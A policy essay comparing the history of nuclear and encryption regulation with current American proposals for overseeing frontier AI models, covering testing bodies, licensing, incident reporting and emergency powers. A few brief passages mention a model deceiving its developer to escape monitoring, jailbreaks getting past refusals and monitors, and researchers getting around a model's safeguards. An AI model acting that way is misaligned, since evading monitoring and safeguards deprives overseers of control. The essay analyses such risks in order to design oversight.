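The closest American precedent is the NSA's relationship with NIST over encryption. The NSA breaks foreign codes, and NIST publishes the methods that civilians use to protect data. In the 1970s NIST's predecessor, the National Bureau of Standards, adopted an IBM design as the Data Encryption Standard after consulting the NSA. Its key was only 56 bits long, and critics suspected that the NSA wanted it short enough to break. In 1998 a civil liberties group built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a key in 56 hours.

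But the design also protected against a method of attack that academic researchers published only around 1990. IBM had known about the method in the 1970s and kept it secret at the NSA's request. The agency's involvement therefore produced a cipher that resisted one sophisticated attack but was weak against a simple search through all the keys.

The Computer Security Act of 1987 made the National Bureau of Standards, now NIST, responsible for security standards on unclassified federal computers and gave the NSA an advisory role. Executive Order 14409 reverses those roles for AI hacking tests, with the NSA director deciding and NIST advising on their design.

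The 1987 arrangement did not prevent a serious failure. In 2006 NIST published a standard that included Dual EC, an NSA method for generating the random numbers that computers use to make secret keys. Dual EC uses two fixed points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve. Multiplying a point on the curve by a number is easy, but finding the number from the result is practically impossible. In each round the generator takes a secret number s, outputs most of one coordinate of the point s × Q, and derives its next secret number from s × P.

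Whoever chose the points could know a number d such that P = d × Q. That person could recover s × Q from one output by trying about 65,000 possibilities for the missing digits. Multiplying it by d gives s × P, which reveals the next secret number and every output after it. Microsoft researchers Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson pointed this out in 2007. In 2013 the New York Times reported, citing documents leaked by former NSA contractor Edward Snowden, that the NSA had written the weakness into the standard. NIST then advised against using Dual EC and withdrew it the next year. Outside advisers told NIST to hire more cryptographers so that it could reject the NSA's advice when necessary.

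The comparison with AI testing is imperfect, because a false rating would not plant a weakness in anyone's software, and the NSA has less to gain from misjudging a model than from reading the world's encrypted messages. But the AI arrangement is worse in one respect. Shumow and Ferguson could find the flaw only because NIST had published the method, whereas nobody without a clearance can examine the new benchmark in the same way.

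NIST had also shown that it could use the NSA's knowledge without depending on it. In 1997 it invited anyone to propose a replacement for the old cipher. Cryptographers around the world spent years attacking the 15 candidates in public while the NSA gave its own assessment, and NIST chose a design by two Belgians. The NSA later approved the winner, the Advanced Encryption Standard, for top-secret information. Hacking tests for AI can't be quite as open, because developers could train their models on published tasks. But AISI publishes how far each model gets in simulated attacks without releasing the networks it uses, and the NSA could report its threshold and scores in the same way.

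## Which parts of the regulator–developer split still work for AI?

People who argue about whether AI resembles nuclear technology often have different parts of nuclear history in mind. Some mean the treaties and inspections that slowed the spread of nuclear weapons, while others mean the safety rules that regulators such as the NRC set for power stations.

In AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), Lauren Kahn and Michael Horowitz, who study military technology, argue that AI has far more uses than nuclear technology and no input that a few governments could withhold as they withhold enriched uranium. They add that even one crude bomb changes a country's standing, while the strategic value of AI rises gradually with its quality. They would rather copy bodies such as the US Food and Drug Administration, which makes no drugs itself but must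 approve new ones before companies can sell them. Their case against the non-proliferation model is therefore compatible with separating regulators from developers.

Vermeer thinks the nuclear model's fit depends on how AI develops. For AI that poses little risk, he considers the Internet's looser arrangements. For AI that is dangerous but cheap, he looks to genetic engineering, where scientists paused some experiments in the 1970s until they had agreed on safety rules. He adds that this works only if people can separate AI research into these categories.

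*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear history. Hatz found that many use it for purposes that don't require a close similarity, such as borrowing concepts, learning from failures and making bold proposals respectable. The works on domestic safety regulation were fairly optimistic about adapting proven methods. However, she included only works that used a nuclear case to make recommendations about AI, so her sample leaves out people who saw no point in doing so.

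The historian Elisabeth Röhrlich, in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, warns against treating nuclear history as a blueprint for governing AI. She points out that most nuclear proliferation crises were disputes over where to draw the line between peaceful and dangerous uses, and that governments adopted the controls they could agree on, which were not always the best ones.

None of this settles whether an AI regulator should look like the NRC. Each part of the 1974 arrangement and its later additions relied on a different condition. A part can work for AI if its condition also holds there, or if lawmakers can supply a substitute.

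### What American law already requires

Congress has not passed a general safety law for frontier models, so the closest equivalents to the nuclear provisions are mostly state laws. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026 and covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. They must report certain incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services and publish information about each new model. Those with revenue above $500 million a year must also publish a safety framework and follow it.

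New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties. It also creates an office for frontier AI inside the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. Neither state requires a license. In December 2025 President Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy, so both states' laws may be challenged in court.

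| Part of the nuclear arrangement | What it relied on | Closest American measure for AI | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate body with its own budget | A trained staff that Congress could move | New York's AI office | Transfers with changes |
| Commissioners protected from removal | A Supreme Court precedent of 1935 | None | Does not transfer to a federal body |
| License before operation | A fixed design, a known site and an accepted standard | Voluntary early access under Executive Order 14409 | Does not transfer |
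| The regulator's own research office | Access to government laboratories | CAISI's testing | Transfers with changes |
| Duty to report defects | People who could recognize a defect | California's incident reports | Transfers with changes |
| Public reports on serious events | A regulator that learned of them | California's yearly summaries, from 2027 | Transfers |
| Protection for employees who speak up | Staff who saw problems first | California's whistleblower rules | Transfers |
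| Resident inspectors | A legal right to enter the site | Embedded evaluators promised by Anthropic and OpenAI | Transfers with changes |

### A separate body, its money and its research

Lawmakers can pass a law that separates the regulator from the developer for AI, as they did for reactors. Making the new regulator competent is harder, as Congress seems to have understood in 1974. The 1974 Act required that the split leave each side with adequate "technical and other resources", and provided that the NRC's funding should reflect the growth of the industry.

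The NRC now recovers most of its budget in fees from the companies it regulates. It asked for $892.3 million for fiscal year 2027, about 8 percent less than in 2026, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC commissioners talk attrition, recruitment, retention at Senate hearing* (2026). CAISI gets about $10 million. An AI regulator might need less than the NRC, which has far more sites to watch, and the AI industry could easily fund it. Ten times CAISI's budget would be about 0.014 percent of what Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend on long-lived assets in 2026. But a regulator that depends on fees from a few large companies has a reason to keep them in business.

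The NRC also inherited experienced staff from the AEC, which an AI regulator could not do, and even the NRC now has trouble keeping its experts. *The NRC Lost A Sixth Of Its Staff* (Freedom Bunker, 2026) quotes Government Accountability Office (GAO) figures showing that the agency's staff fell from 2,957 in July 2024 to 2,477 in June 2026. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told senators that the agency had lost "the very senior, most experienced folks" (FedScoop, *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*).

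Freedom Bunker, which published the figures in an opinion piece, thinks the losses matter less than they seem. It notes that most of the people GAO consulted were not worried about safety or delays, and that the NRC had grown to about 4,000 employees by 2010 to handle an expected wave of new reactors, most of which were never built. But GAO (2026) reported that the NRC had not carried out any of nine priority recommendations from the year before. GAO said its recommendations would help ensure the agency had enough knowledgeable staff for license reviews.

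The 1974 Act let the NRC's research office do or commission studies, and required ERDA to give the NRC information and physical access to its facilities. Other federal agencies had to provide research services at cost. This worked because the government owned the laboratories where much reactor research took place.

For AI, the equivalent facilities belong to companies. A regulator could test finished models on government computers, and the Energy Department has powerful ones. But to study how a dangerous skill appears during training, the regulator would need copies of the model from different stages of training, which only the developer has. CAISI's agreements are voluntary, so a developer can decline to share those copies. The research office would therefore still work for AI if a law gave it computing time and a right to the models, including versions without safeguards.

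### Reporting what goes wrong

The 1974 Act put a personal duty on directors and responsible officers of firms that built, owned, operated or supplied parts for a nuclear facility. If they learned that the facility had a defect that could create a substantial safety hazard, they had to tell the NRC immediately unless they knew the agency had already been adequately informed. Anyone who knowingly failed to report faced a fine. Firms had to post these rules prominently on their premises.

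The nuclear rule covers defects that *could* cause harm. California's law is narrower. It counts theft of model weights or loss of control of a model as a critical safety incident only if death or injury results. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, if the episode shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. This part is closer to the nuclear rule because nobody has to be hurt first. California normally gives developers 15 days to report, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. New York will allow 72 hours.

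If California applied the nuclear standard, a developer would have to report stolen weights at once, since the thief could run the model. Deciding which flaws developers should report is harder, because all models make mistakes and a jailbreak may work on any of them. Hatz describes one proposal for developers to agree in advance on a list of reportable events, as nuclear operators and airlines do.

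Even a good list depends on people recognizing what they see. In September 1977, a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio, and operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling water. The following February, an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, the company that designed the reactor, warned colleagues that the same mistake could damage the core of another plant, and proposed new instructions. By March 1979, the duty to report defects was already law, but the company had still not sent the instructions to its customers. That month, operators at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania made the same mistake, and about half the reactor's core melted.

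The NRC must report serious events to Congress. The 1974 Act required quarterly reports, later made annual, that give the date, place, cause and likely consequences of each event and what the NRC did to prevent a repeat. The NRC also had to tell the public the basic facts within 15 days of learning of an event. Little in these requirements is specific to reactors, so a legislature could copy them nearly word for word for AI. California will instead publish a yearly summary from 2027 that combines the incidents and removes names. This protects trade secrets and may make companies more willing to report, but it will make it hard for outsiders to learn what happened at a particular company.

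### People inside the company

In 1978, Congress barred nuclear employers and their contractors from firing or punishing staff for raising safety concerns. The Labor Department can order a company to rehire fired workers and repay lost wages. AI probably needs this protection more than nuclear power does, because outsiders cannot see a training run as they can a power plant, and may not know that an experiment happened.

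California's frontier AI law protects whistleblowers, but only those whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. It also requires large developers to set up an anonymous channel for these employees' concerns. A programmer who found a problem by accident would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law, which mostly protects reports of illegal acts. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, proposed federal protection for AI workers.

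Companies can also silence staff by threatening their pay rather than their jobs. Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements said that departing staff could lose shares they had already earned if they criticized the company. To protect AI staff, a rule written for power station workers would need to cover this kind of pay.

The NRC stations its own employees, called resident inspectors, inside nuclear plants. It began doing so in the late 1970s and extended the program after Three Mile Island. Each operating plant has two, according to the NRC. They have a legal right to go anywhere in the plant, and they may not stay at one site indefinitely, partly so that they don't become too friendly with its managers. "We have found stuff the plants did not find," an agency employee told CNN, calling some of the discoveries significant.

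In September 2026 Dario Amodei proposed something similar for AI in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He committed Anthropic to hosting embedded third-party evaluators, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. These evaluators could see far more than a tester who gets a finished model for a few weeks, but they would be there at the company's invitation, which the company could usually withdraw.

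Embedded evaluators would also need a different kind of access than reactor inspectors have. A reactor inspector can walk to a pump and check it, while an AI developer's work is spread across data centers, code and staff messages. Evaluators would have to be able to read training logs, try internal versions of the model and question the people who built it. A law could grant this access, as nuclear law does for the NRC's inspectors, and could have the government choose and pay the evaluators.

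### Licensing a product that keeps changing

*The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* (Gross, 1976) describes how, under the AEC, a utility needed a construction permit before it built a reactor and an operating license before it started it up. The staff and an outside committee of experts studied the design for about a year before the compulsory public hearing on the permit. For the operating license, the AEC held a hearing only if an affected person asked for one. The regulator could reach a decision because it was judging a particular design for a particular site.

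Reactors change after licensing too. Under NRC rules, an owner can alter the plant without permission unless the change fails one of several tests, for example by more than minimally increasing the likelihood of an accident or creating the possibility of a new type of accident. Engineers can usually apply these tests because they know what each pump and valve does.

An AI developer often cannot tell before testing whether an update will significantly change what a model can do. More training can give the model skills nobody planned, and a new tool or more time to think can let the same weights do things they could not do before. The newer version of Claude Mythos Preview that did better in the British tests kept the same name. If every update needed a new license, the regulator would never finish, but exempting small updates would require developers to know which ones were small before testing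 them.

The FDA has dealt with part of this problem for medical devices that use AI by letting a manufacturer submit a plan that describes future changes and how it will test them. Once the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. But both sides can check whether an updated device still does its stated job, such as spotting strokes on a brain scan, while a general model has no single purpose to check.

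Review time is another obstacle. Freedom Bunker celebrates the NRC's approval of a small reactor's construction in 14 months, four months ahead of schedule. That delay is tolerable for a power station that runs for decades, but a frontier model could be obsolete before such a review ended, since open-weight models have lately trailed the best closed ones by only a few months. And once a developer publishes a model's weights, a regulator cannot usefully suspend the license.

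A license could still cover something more stable than a model, such as a company's security for its weights. It would then be more like a bank's license than a reactor's. Currently, the United States has voluntary early access to models for up to 30 days, and California requires developers to publish a report when they release a new or substantially modified model, but neither measure lets a government block a release.

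### Measuring risk without a settled method

The NRC's basic legal test is whether there is "reasonable assurance of adequate protection" for the public. This gives engineers little to calculate with, so over time they made it more concrete. A common benchmark is that an accident should severely damage a reactor's core no more than once in 10,000 years of operation.

Analysts estimate that figure by multiplying how often something goes wrong by the chance that each safeguard then fails. If a pipe breaks once in 1,000 years and two emergency pumps each fail independently one time in 100, both pumps fail after a break once in 10 million years. If one pump failure in ten has a cause that disables both, such as a flooded room, both fail after a break about once in a million years. Much of the work is finding these shared causes.

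The method breaks down when someone is trying to make the safeguards fail. In OpenAI's jailbreak tests, 8.5 percent of requests get past GPT-6 Astra's refusals. If a separate monitor missed 5 percent of those, both safeguards would fail on about 0.4 percent of requests. An attacker who made 500 independent attempts would then have an 88 percent chance of at least one success, unless the company noticed his failed attempts and cut him off. He would also learn from each refusal and improve his later attempts, whereas the pumps in a nuclear plant don't adapt to its safeguards.

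Most AI tests measure what a model can do, but risk also depends on other factors, such as who has the model and how well potential victims can defend themselves. Two regulators could therefore agree on a test score and still disagree about whether to allow the model's release.

Nuclear regulators also began without a settled method. The AEC licensed reactors for years before the first full study of accident probabilities came out in 1975. It chose a few severe accidents, such as a sudden break of the largest cooling pipe, and required the designer to show that the plant could cope with them. An AI regulator could choose its own list, perhaps including theft of the weights and a skilled attempt to get help with a virus, and require the developer to prove that its safeguards hold. Hatz found similar proposals in her review. The weakness of this approach is that the list can miss important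 dangers. The accident at Three Mile Island began with a much smaller fault than a broken main pipe, and a list for AI could leave out skills that nobody has thought to test.

### Separation did not end charges of capture

Critics of the AEC said the industry had "captured" it. Gross describes citizens who believed the staff and the utility had settled everything before the hearing began, and license denials were in fact rare. The industry blamed opponents for delays, but a government survey of 28 plants due to open in 1973 ranked legal challenges seventh of ten causes. They accounted for 9 plant-months of delay, compared with 84 for poor labor productivity.

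The NRC inherited the Atomic Energy Commission's regulatory staff, along with the suspicion that its regulators favored the industry. President Carter's commission on Three Mile Island concluded in 1979 that the NRC had sometimes put the industry's convenience ahead of safety. In 1987 a House subcommittee published a report titled *NRC Coziness with Industry*.

In 2001 NRC staff wanted to shut down Davis-Besse, the same Ohio reactor, by the end of the year to look for cracks, but the agency let it run until February 2002 at the owner's request. Workers then found that leaking acid had eaten a football-sized hole through the reactor's thick steel lid, leaving only about a centimeter of inner lining. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had waited in large part to limit the owner's financial losses. The NRC had resident inspectors at the plant while the hole grew.

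A regulator with no duty to promote an industry can still sympathize with it, because it depends on the same experts and hears constantly about the companies' costs. An AI regulator that hired most of its staff from a few developers would face the same pressure. Critics also commonly complain that regulators are too cautious. President Trump accused the NRC of failing to approve reactors for decades, and The Regulatory Review's *The End of NRC Independence and the Future of Nuclear Safety* (2026) argues that the agency's caution taught companies to leave safety analysis to the regulator.

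### What happened to the NRC's independence

The 1974 Act gave the NRC five commissioners with staggered five-year terms and allowed no more than three from one party. The President could remove a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". This rule relied on *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 Supreme Court decision that let Congress protect members of such commissions from removal.

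In May 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which told the NRC to rewrite its regulations and decide on reactor applications within 18 months. The following month he fired Commissioner Christopher Hanson, a Democrat, without stating a cause. Hanson was the first commissioner a president had fired since the agency began work in 1975, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump fires Democratic member of Nuclear Regulatory Commission*.

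On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court overturned the 1935 precedent by 6 votes to 3 in *Trump v. Slaughter*, a case about the Federal Trade Commission. The National Law Review's *Supreme Court Rules That Independent Agency Commissioners Can Be Terminated* (2026) lists the NRC among the agencies whose members the President can now remove without cause. On the same day the Court kept removal protection for the Federal Reserve's governors, citing the long history of central banks, which the NRC, created in 1974, does not share.

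The NRC is still legally separate from the Energy Department, which develops reactors and runs the weapons laboratories, but in practice the two have moved closer. E&E News' *How the NRC lost its independence* reports that Energy Department officials sit on an NRC board that carries out the 2025 order. This again involves the department that promotes nuclear power in planning the regulator's rules, which Congress tried to end in 1974.

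The NRC's rewriting covers 47 regulations and 71 guidance documents, according to a September 2026 letter on the Senate Appropriations Committee's website (2026). The letter supports efficient rules but expresses doubt that the NRC has studied the combined effect of the changes. One proposal would replace the requirement to keep radiation doses as low as reasonably achievable with fixed thresholds. The NRC estimates that its new oversight program will cut routine inspection hours by 38 percent, which it says is justified by plants' strong records.

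A rule published in November would reduce the work of the NRC's outside committee of reactor experts. The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026) reports that the committee would stop its regular reviews of the agency's safety research and lose its power to recommend new rules and get an answer within 90 days. The rule takes effect in February 2027 unless the NRC receives significant objections. Another new rule lets companies reuse test data from Energy and Defense Department reactor projects. According to FedScoop, the NRC said in that rule that it would still review every application independently.

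It is too early to say whether any of this has made reactors less safe. Faster approvals might mean that the NRC has dropped useless steps or that it has stopped asking hard questions, and one early approval is not enough to tell which. The American Nuclear Society's *NRC commissioners testify before U.S. House subcommittee* reports that all five commissioners told a House panel in the spring of 2026 that the agency's independence was critical to the future of nuclear energy. The Regulatory Review's essay goes further and argues that accidents are now more likely because a commissioner who resists political pressure can lose the job, though this is a prediction. The essay also lists safeguards that survive, including the agency's legal duty to protect the public, court review, insurers who can raise premiums, and Congress.

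Under the ruling, Congress can still create a commission to regulate frontier models, fund it separately and require members from both parties, but it probably can no longer stop a president from firing them. The Court left open a narrow exception for bodies that exercise no executive power. An institute that only tested models and published the results might qualify, though one that issued licenses or fines would not. The ruling rests on the federal Constitution's grant of power to the President, so it does not bind the states in the same way. In California, for example, the governor appoints the members of the Public Utilities Commission, but only the legislature can remove them, by a two-thirds vote of each house.

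## How would proposed AI overseers keep judge, builder and buyer apart?

In 1974 Congress had to separate the judge of reactor safety from only one organization, the developer. An AI overseer has to be independent of two groups. The companies that build frontier models want to release them quickly. The government agencies that buy the models, such as the NSA and the Defense Department, may want to keep a dangerous capability for their own use.

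Making an overseer less dependent on AI companies tends to make it more dependent on government, and vice versa. If companies fund it, it can ignore the Pentagon more easily than it can ignore them. If it sits inside a government department, companies have less influence over it, but its head answers to the same president as the agencies that use the models. Secrecy also increases its dependence on government. A detailed report on how a model broke into a power company's network would help an attacker, so officials will classify some test results. Anyone who reads those results needs a security clearance, which the government grants and can withdraw.

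### A self-regulator modeled on Wall Street's

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organization that regulates American stockbrokers. Firms that trade for the public must join FINRA and pay its fees. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, supervises FINRA, approves its rules and hears appeals against its penalties.

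Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, expects industry to supply most of the oversight body's money, because the body would need top researchers and a great deal of computing power. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers, though he does not say who would appoint them. The body would choose benchmarks and update its tests, perhaps every quarter. Any model that scored above the thresholds would count as frontier-class, regardless of its country of origin or whether its developer published the weights.

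At first, developers would volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. Companies would help design the early tests, and the body would later write its own and keep them private so that developers could not train models to pass them. It would work with federal agencies and the national laboratories on national security risks. If the danger seemed serious enough, it could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading companies.

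The White House was soon considering its own version. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), a Bloomberg story, describes an independent regulator that would vet models with industry input. The regulator would report to the SEC, according to Wallstreetcn's *报道：美国考虑设立类似FINRA的监管机构，来审查顶尖AI模型*, a Chinese summary of the same story. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped draft the plan, and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, was reviewing it.

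Some of the executives the idea would regulate have welcomed it. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed it and Sam Altman called it "thoughtful", Fortune (2026) reported. This support worries critics such as Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican. "No to them writing the regulations," he said of AI executives at a September hearing, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. He also opposes an antitrust exemption, which the companies might need before they could agree on a slowdown.

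In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026) compare industry funding to how credit-rating agencies were paid before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies to rate the mortgage securities they created, and could switch to an agency that gave higher ratings. FINRA tries to limit its members' influence by giving public representatives more board seats than industry. That may not be enough, because public representatives can develop conflicts of interest too.

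The comparison with credit ratings is strongest while review is voluntary, because a company that dislikes the reviewers can leave. If the law later required every developer to use one body and pay its fees, no developer could shop around for a better grade. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission already gets most of its budget from mandatory fees.

Hassabis wanted the body to open "before year-end", according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). By early December the administration had not announced one and was working instead on September's voluntary accord. On 3 December the companies that signed the accord committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The accord has outside auditors but lacks the compulsory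 membership and SEC oversight that give FINRA its force.

### Separating the standards, the tools and the testing

Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy accept a body like FINRA but want to divide its work. Nguyen and Tabassi worked at the two government agencies most involved in testing AI, Nguyen as the NSA's chief AI officer and Tabassi as chief AI adviser at NIST. Duffy works on technology policy at the Council on Foreign Relations, the think tank that published their plan in July.

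They divide oversight into three functions and pay for them differently:

- Specifications define what "safe" and "tested" mean, for example how far a model may get in a simulated attack on a hospital. Only neutral money from outside the industry would pay for this work.
- Infrastructure is the shared equipment for testing, such as the simulated hospital network. Companies would pay for it through an engineering group such as MLCommons, which runs common benchmarks for AI.
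- Evaluation is the testing itself. Organizations that serve the public interest would do it, for instance RAND, which has long experience of classified research, together with the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group.

The companies would commit several years of funding and grant access to their models in the same agreement, so that they could not quietly withdraw either. The access would include unreleased models that a company uses internally. Companies now grant access one release at a time under non-disclosure agreements.

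The plan also handles secrets more carefully than Hassabis's. A small group of cleared people in the intelligence agencies would tell the testers about current threats but would not write the tests. Results would be divided into three levels: public ratings, confidential findings for the company, and classified details of dangerous skills. The authors want to settle these levels before there are any classified findings, because officials tend to classify more when nobody has set limits.

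These safeguards mostly limit the companies' influence, and the plan is weaker on the influence of agencies that buy models. RAND does a great deal of research for the Defense Department, so pairing it with a civil liberties group would only partly balance that relationship. Neutral funding for the specifications would also be hard to find, since large donors to AI research often made their fortunes in technology and the government is itself a customer. The plan also gives no one the power to stop a model that fails. Nguyen and colleagues concede that no institution has yet evaluated frontier models at scale and that early results would deserve only provisional confidence, but they see these as reasons to get the design right, not to wait. On a Lawfare podcast, Nguyen called for "more voices outside of the frontier labs and the governments".

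A narrower proposal has the same weakness. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that Executive Order 14409 lets the NSA director both set the classified standard and decide which models meet it. The federation would bring in federally funded research centers, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors and leave the final decision to cleared agencies. These centers take no money from AI developers, and they already have secure buildings and cleared staff. But the Defense Department would choose them and already sponsors several of them, so they would depend financially on a buyer.

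In early December the three-function plan was still only a think tank's proposal.

### Testing inside the Energy Department

Hawley and Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, would give the testing to the Department of Energy, which inherited the AEC's weapons work through ERDA. Their bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), would require the Energy Secretary to set up a testing program within 90 days. The program would cover systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. The Secretary could propose a different definition, but Congress would have to approve it by joint resolution. Any compute threshold goes out of date quickly, and the need for congressional approval would make this one slow to change.

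Developers would have to take part and hand over whatever the program needed, including code, training data and model weights. No other proposal guarantees this much access. A company that deployed a model without cooperating would pay at least $1 million a day.

The bill sets no safety standard that a model must meet before release. The program would test the model, including with skilled attackers who tried to get around its safeguards, and give the developer a formal report on the risks. It could recommend containment measures but not impose them, so a developer that had cooperated could release its model immediately, even if the results were terrible. Within 360 days the Secretary would have to recommend to Congress a permanent system of oversight, which could include licensing. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

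The companies would have no seat on a board and would pay no fees, so the program would be well protected from the builders. It would be much closer to the buyers, because the Energy Secretary also oversees the weapons laboratories and the Genesis Mission. The bill would give a new safety job to the Energy Department, the successor to the development side of the AEC, which lost safety regulation in 1974. The bill's definition of a dangerous incident covers the risk of "weaponization" by foreign governments, terrorists and other adversaries of the United States, but not by the United States itself.

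Collecting weights also creates a security risk. Nguyen and colleagues warn that any body with early access to every company's models would be a prime target for spies, and this program could hold the models themselves. The department has long experience guarding secrets, but in July 2025 it disclosed that hackers had used a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint software to reach a small number of its systems, including some at its nuclear weapons agency.

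Supporters can answer that the laboratories already have cleared scientists and powerful computers, which a new agency would take years to assemble. The department also does not sell frontier models, so its conflict of interest is milder than the AEC's was. The bill asks for independent assessments by outsiders "to the extent feasible", which is a weak promise but better than none. Its sponsors contrast it with the alternative, writing to congressional leaders in September that "industry-led evaluations are not enough", in a letter quoted by Solender (2026) in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*.

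They were asking for a vote because the bill had stalled. According to *S. 2938*, LegisLetter's tracking page for the bill, the Senate sent it to the Commerce Committee in September 2025 and had taken no further action by June 2026. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January unless both chambers pass it first.

### A stronger CAISI

Other lawmakers would build on NIST and its civilian testers at CAISI. In July, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, proposed a testing process led by NIST, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). In October, Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat from Washington State, proposed a framework in which NIST would write safety standards, and government and independent experts would test models continuously. Auditors would check that a developer met the standards before it released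 a covered model, and developers would have to give qualified testers the access they needed, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*.

Congress would fund a stronger CAISI, which would not depend on company fees or the Pentagon. But the president's appointees would run it within the Commerce Department, which promotes American technology, and the White House has already told CAISI to stop publishing its results. A law could require publication, but it could not easily protect a director from dismissal.

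A more practical difficulty is that evaluators may not keep up with releases. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined a framework that would make a CAISI evaluation compulsory before release. CAISI could not block a model, and a developer could go ahead if the evaluation was not finished by a deadline. The number of models evaluated before release would therefore depend on CAISI's staffing. If five companies each released a model every two months and CAISI could finish two evaluations in that time, three of every five models would reach the public before their evaluations were finished.

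A deadline does protect companies from a regulator that blocks a product by delaying it, which matters when a model can be obsolete within months. More money and staff would ease the problem without removing the deadline, but CAISI's $10 million budget would have to grow many times over. Part of the increase would have to pay for cleared staff and classified computers, or CAISI would depend on the NSA for the most sensitive tests, as NIST once did for advice on encryption.

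Congress had passed neither senator's plan by early December. Cantwell could chair the Commerce Committee from January, now that Democrats have won the Senate. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill went to the same committee, so as chair she would have a strong say in whether NIST or the Energy Department does the testing.

### An agency with emergency powers

The proposals so far concentrate on finding dangers. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) focuses more on what the government does next. Its example is the June shutdown of two Anthropic models. Amazon's researchers had reportedly found a way around the models' safeguards, and its chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Bessent about it. The Commerce Department's order came within about a day. It is unclear whether any third party had checked the claim.

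Rasser wants Congress to create an agency that would review the security of every major developer's frontier models by the same process. It would have new legal powers to impose emergency remedies in proportion to the problem, so officials would not have to stretch export law. It might, for example, suspend a model's coding tools for a week while engineers repaired a safeguard, and leave the rest of the service running. He also asks for proper funding, protections against capture, and a way for allied governments to recognize one another's reviews.

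He expects critics to say that the companies would capture such an agency or that whoever held power would politicize it. He answers that this has already happened without an agency, because in June a private company's unchecked claim led to a public order. That is a good argument against the present arrangement, but it doesn't show that a new agency would do better. After the Supreme Court's June ruling, the president could probably fire the agency's leaders, so its independence would have to come from published criteria, fixed procedures and the courts.

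Dario Amodei also wants a government agency that can block a release, on the model of the Federal Aviation Administration, and he wants it to have the power from its first day, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). No bill matches Rasser's design exactly, but several would let the government stop a model, and they differ over who decides:

- Under the FRONTIER Act, which the California Republican Jay Obernolte introduced in the House in June, the Commerce Secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use on finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". The Secretary would not need a judge's permission.
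- Another bill would make the Commerce Department ask a judge. According to Mehr News Agency's *تلاش آنتروپیک برای دخالت در قانونگذاری هوش مصنوعی*, which relays Reuters and Politico, the risk would have to be foreseeable and imminent, and threaten more than $1 billion in damage or death or injury to more than 50 people. Developers could pay the independent evaluators as long as the fee did not depend on the result, and evaluators who found an immediate danger would have 72 hours to tell the department. Anthropic said the bill reflected proposals it had made earlier in the year.
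- In September Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would let the government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

A minister-style order is faster than going through a judge, but a judge is harder to pressure. The government's speed in June was as much a problem as an advantage, because it acted before anyone had published evidence.

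None of these bills had become law by early December. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, cite a Politico report that Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, was rewriting the FRONTIER Act and might go ahead without Obernolte. Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats in January, but most Senate bills need 60 votes. President Trump has called warnings that AI will take over the world a "hoax". If he vetoed a bill, overriding him would take two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 and 67 votes if everyone votes, including at least 11 Republican senators.

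### The designs side by side

The ratings below are judgments about the proposals as published, and a detailed law could change several of them.

| Design | Independent of builders? | Independent of buyers? | Guaranteed access to models? | Able to work with classified results? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FINRA-style standards body | Weak, since companies pay and help write the early tests | Fairly strong, though weapons laboratories may do some testing | Only after the voluntary stage | Partly, through federal agencies and laboratories |
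| Three separate functions | Fairly strong | Moderate, since some likely testers also work for the Pentagon | Yes, by contract | Yes, through three levels of disclosure |
| Energy Department program | Strong | Weak | Yes, by law, including the weights | Yes |
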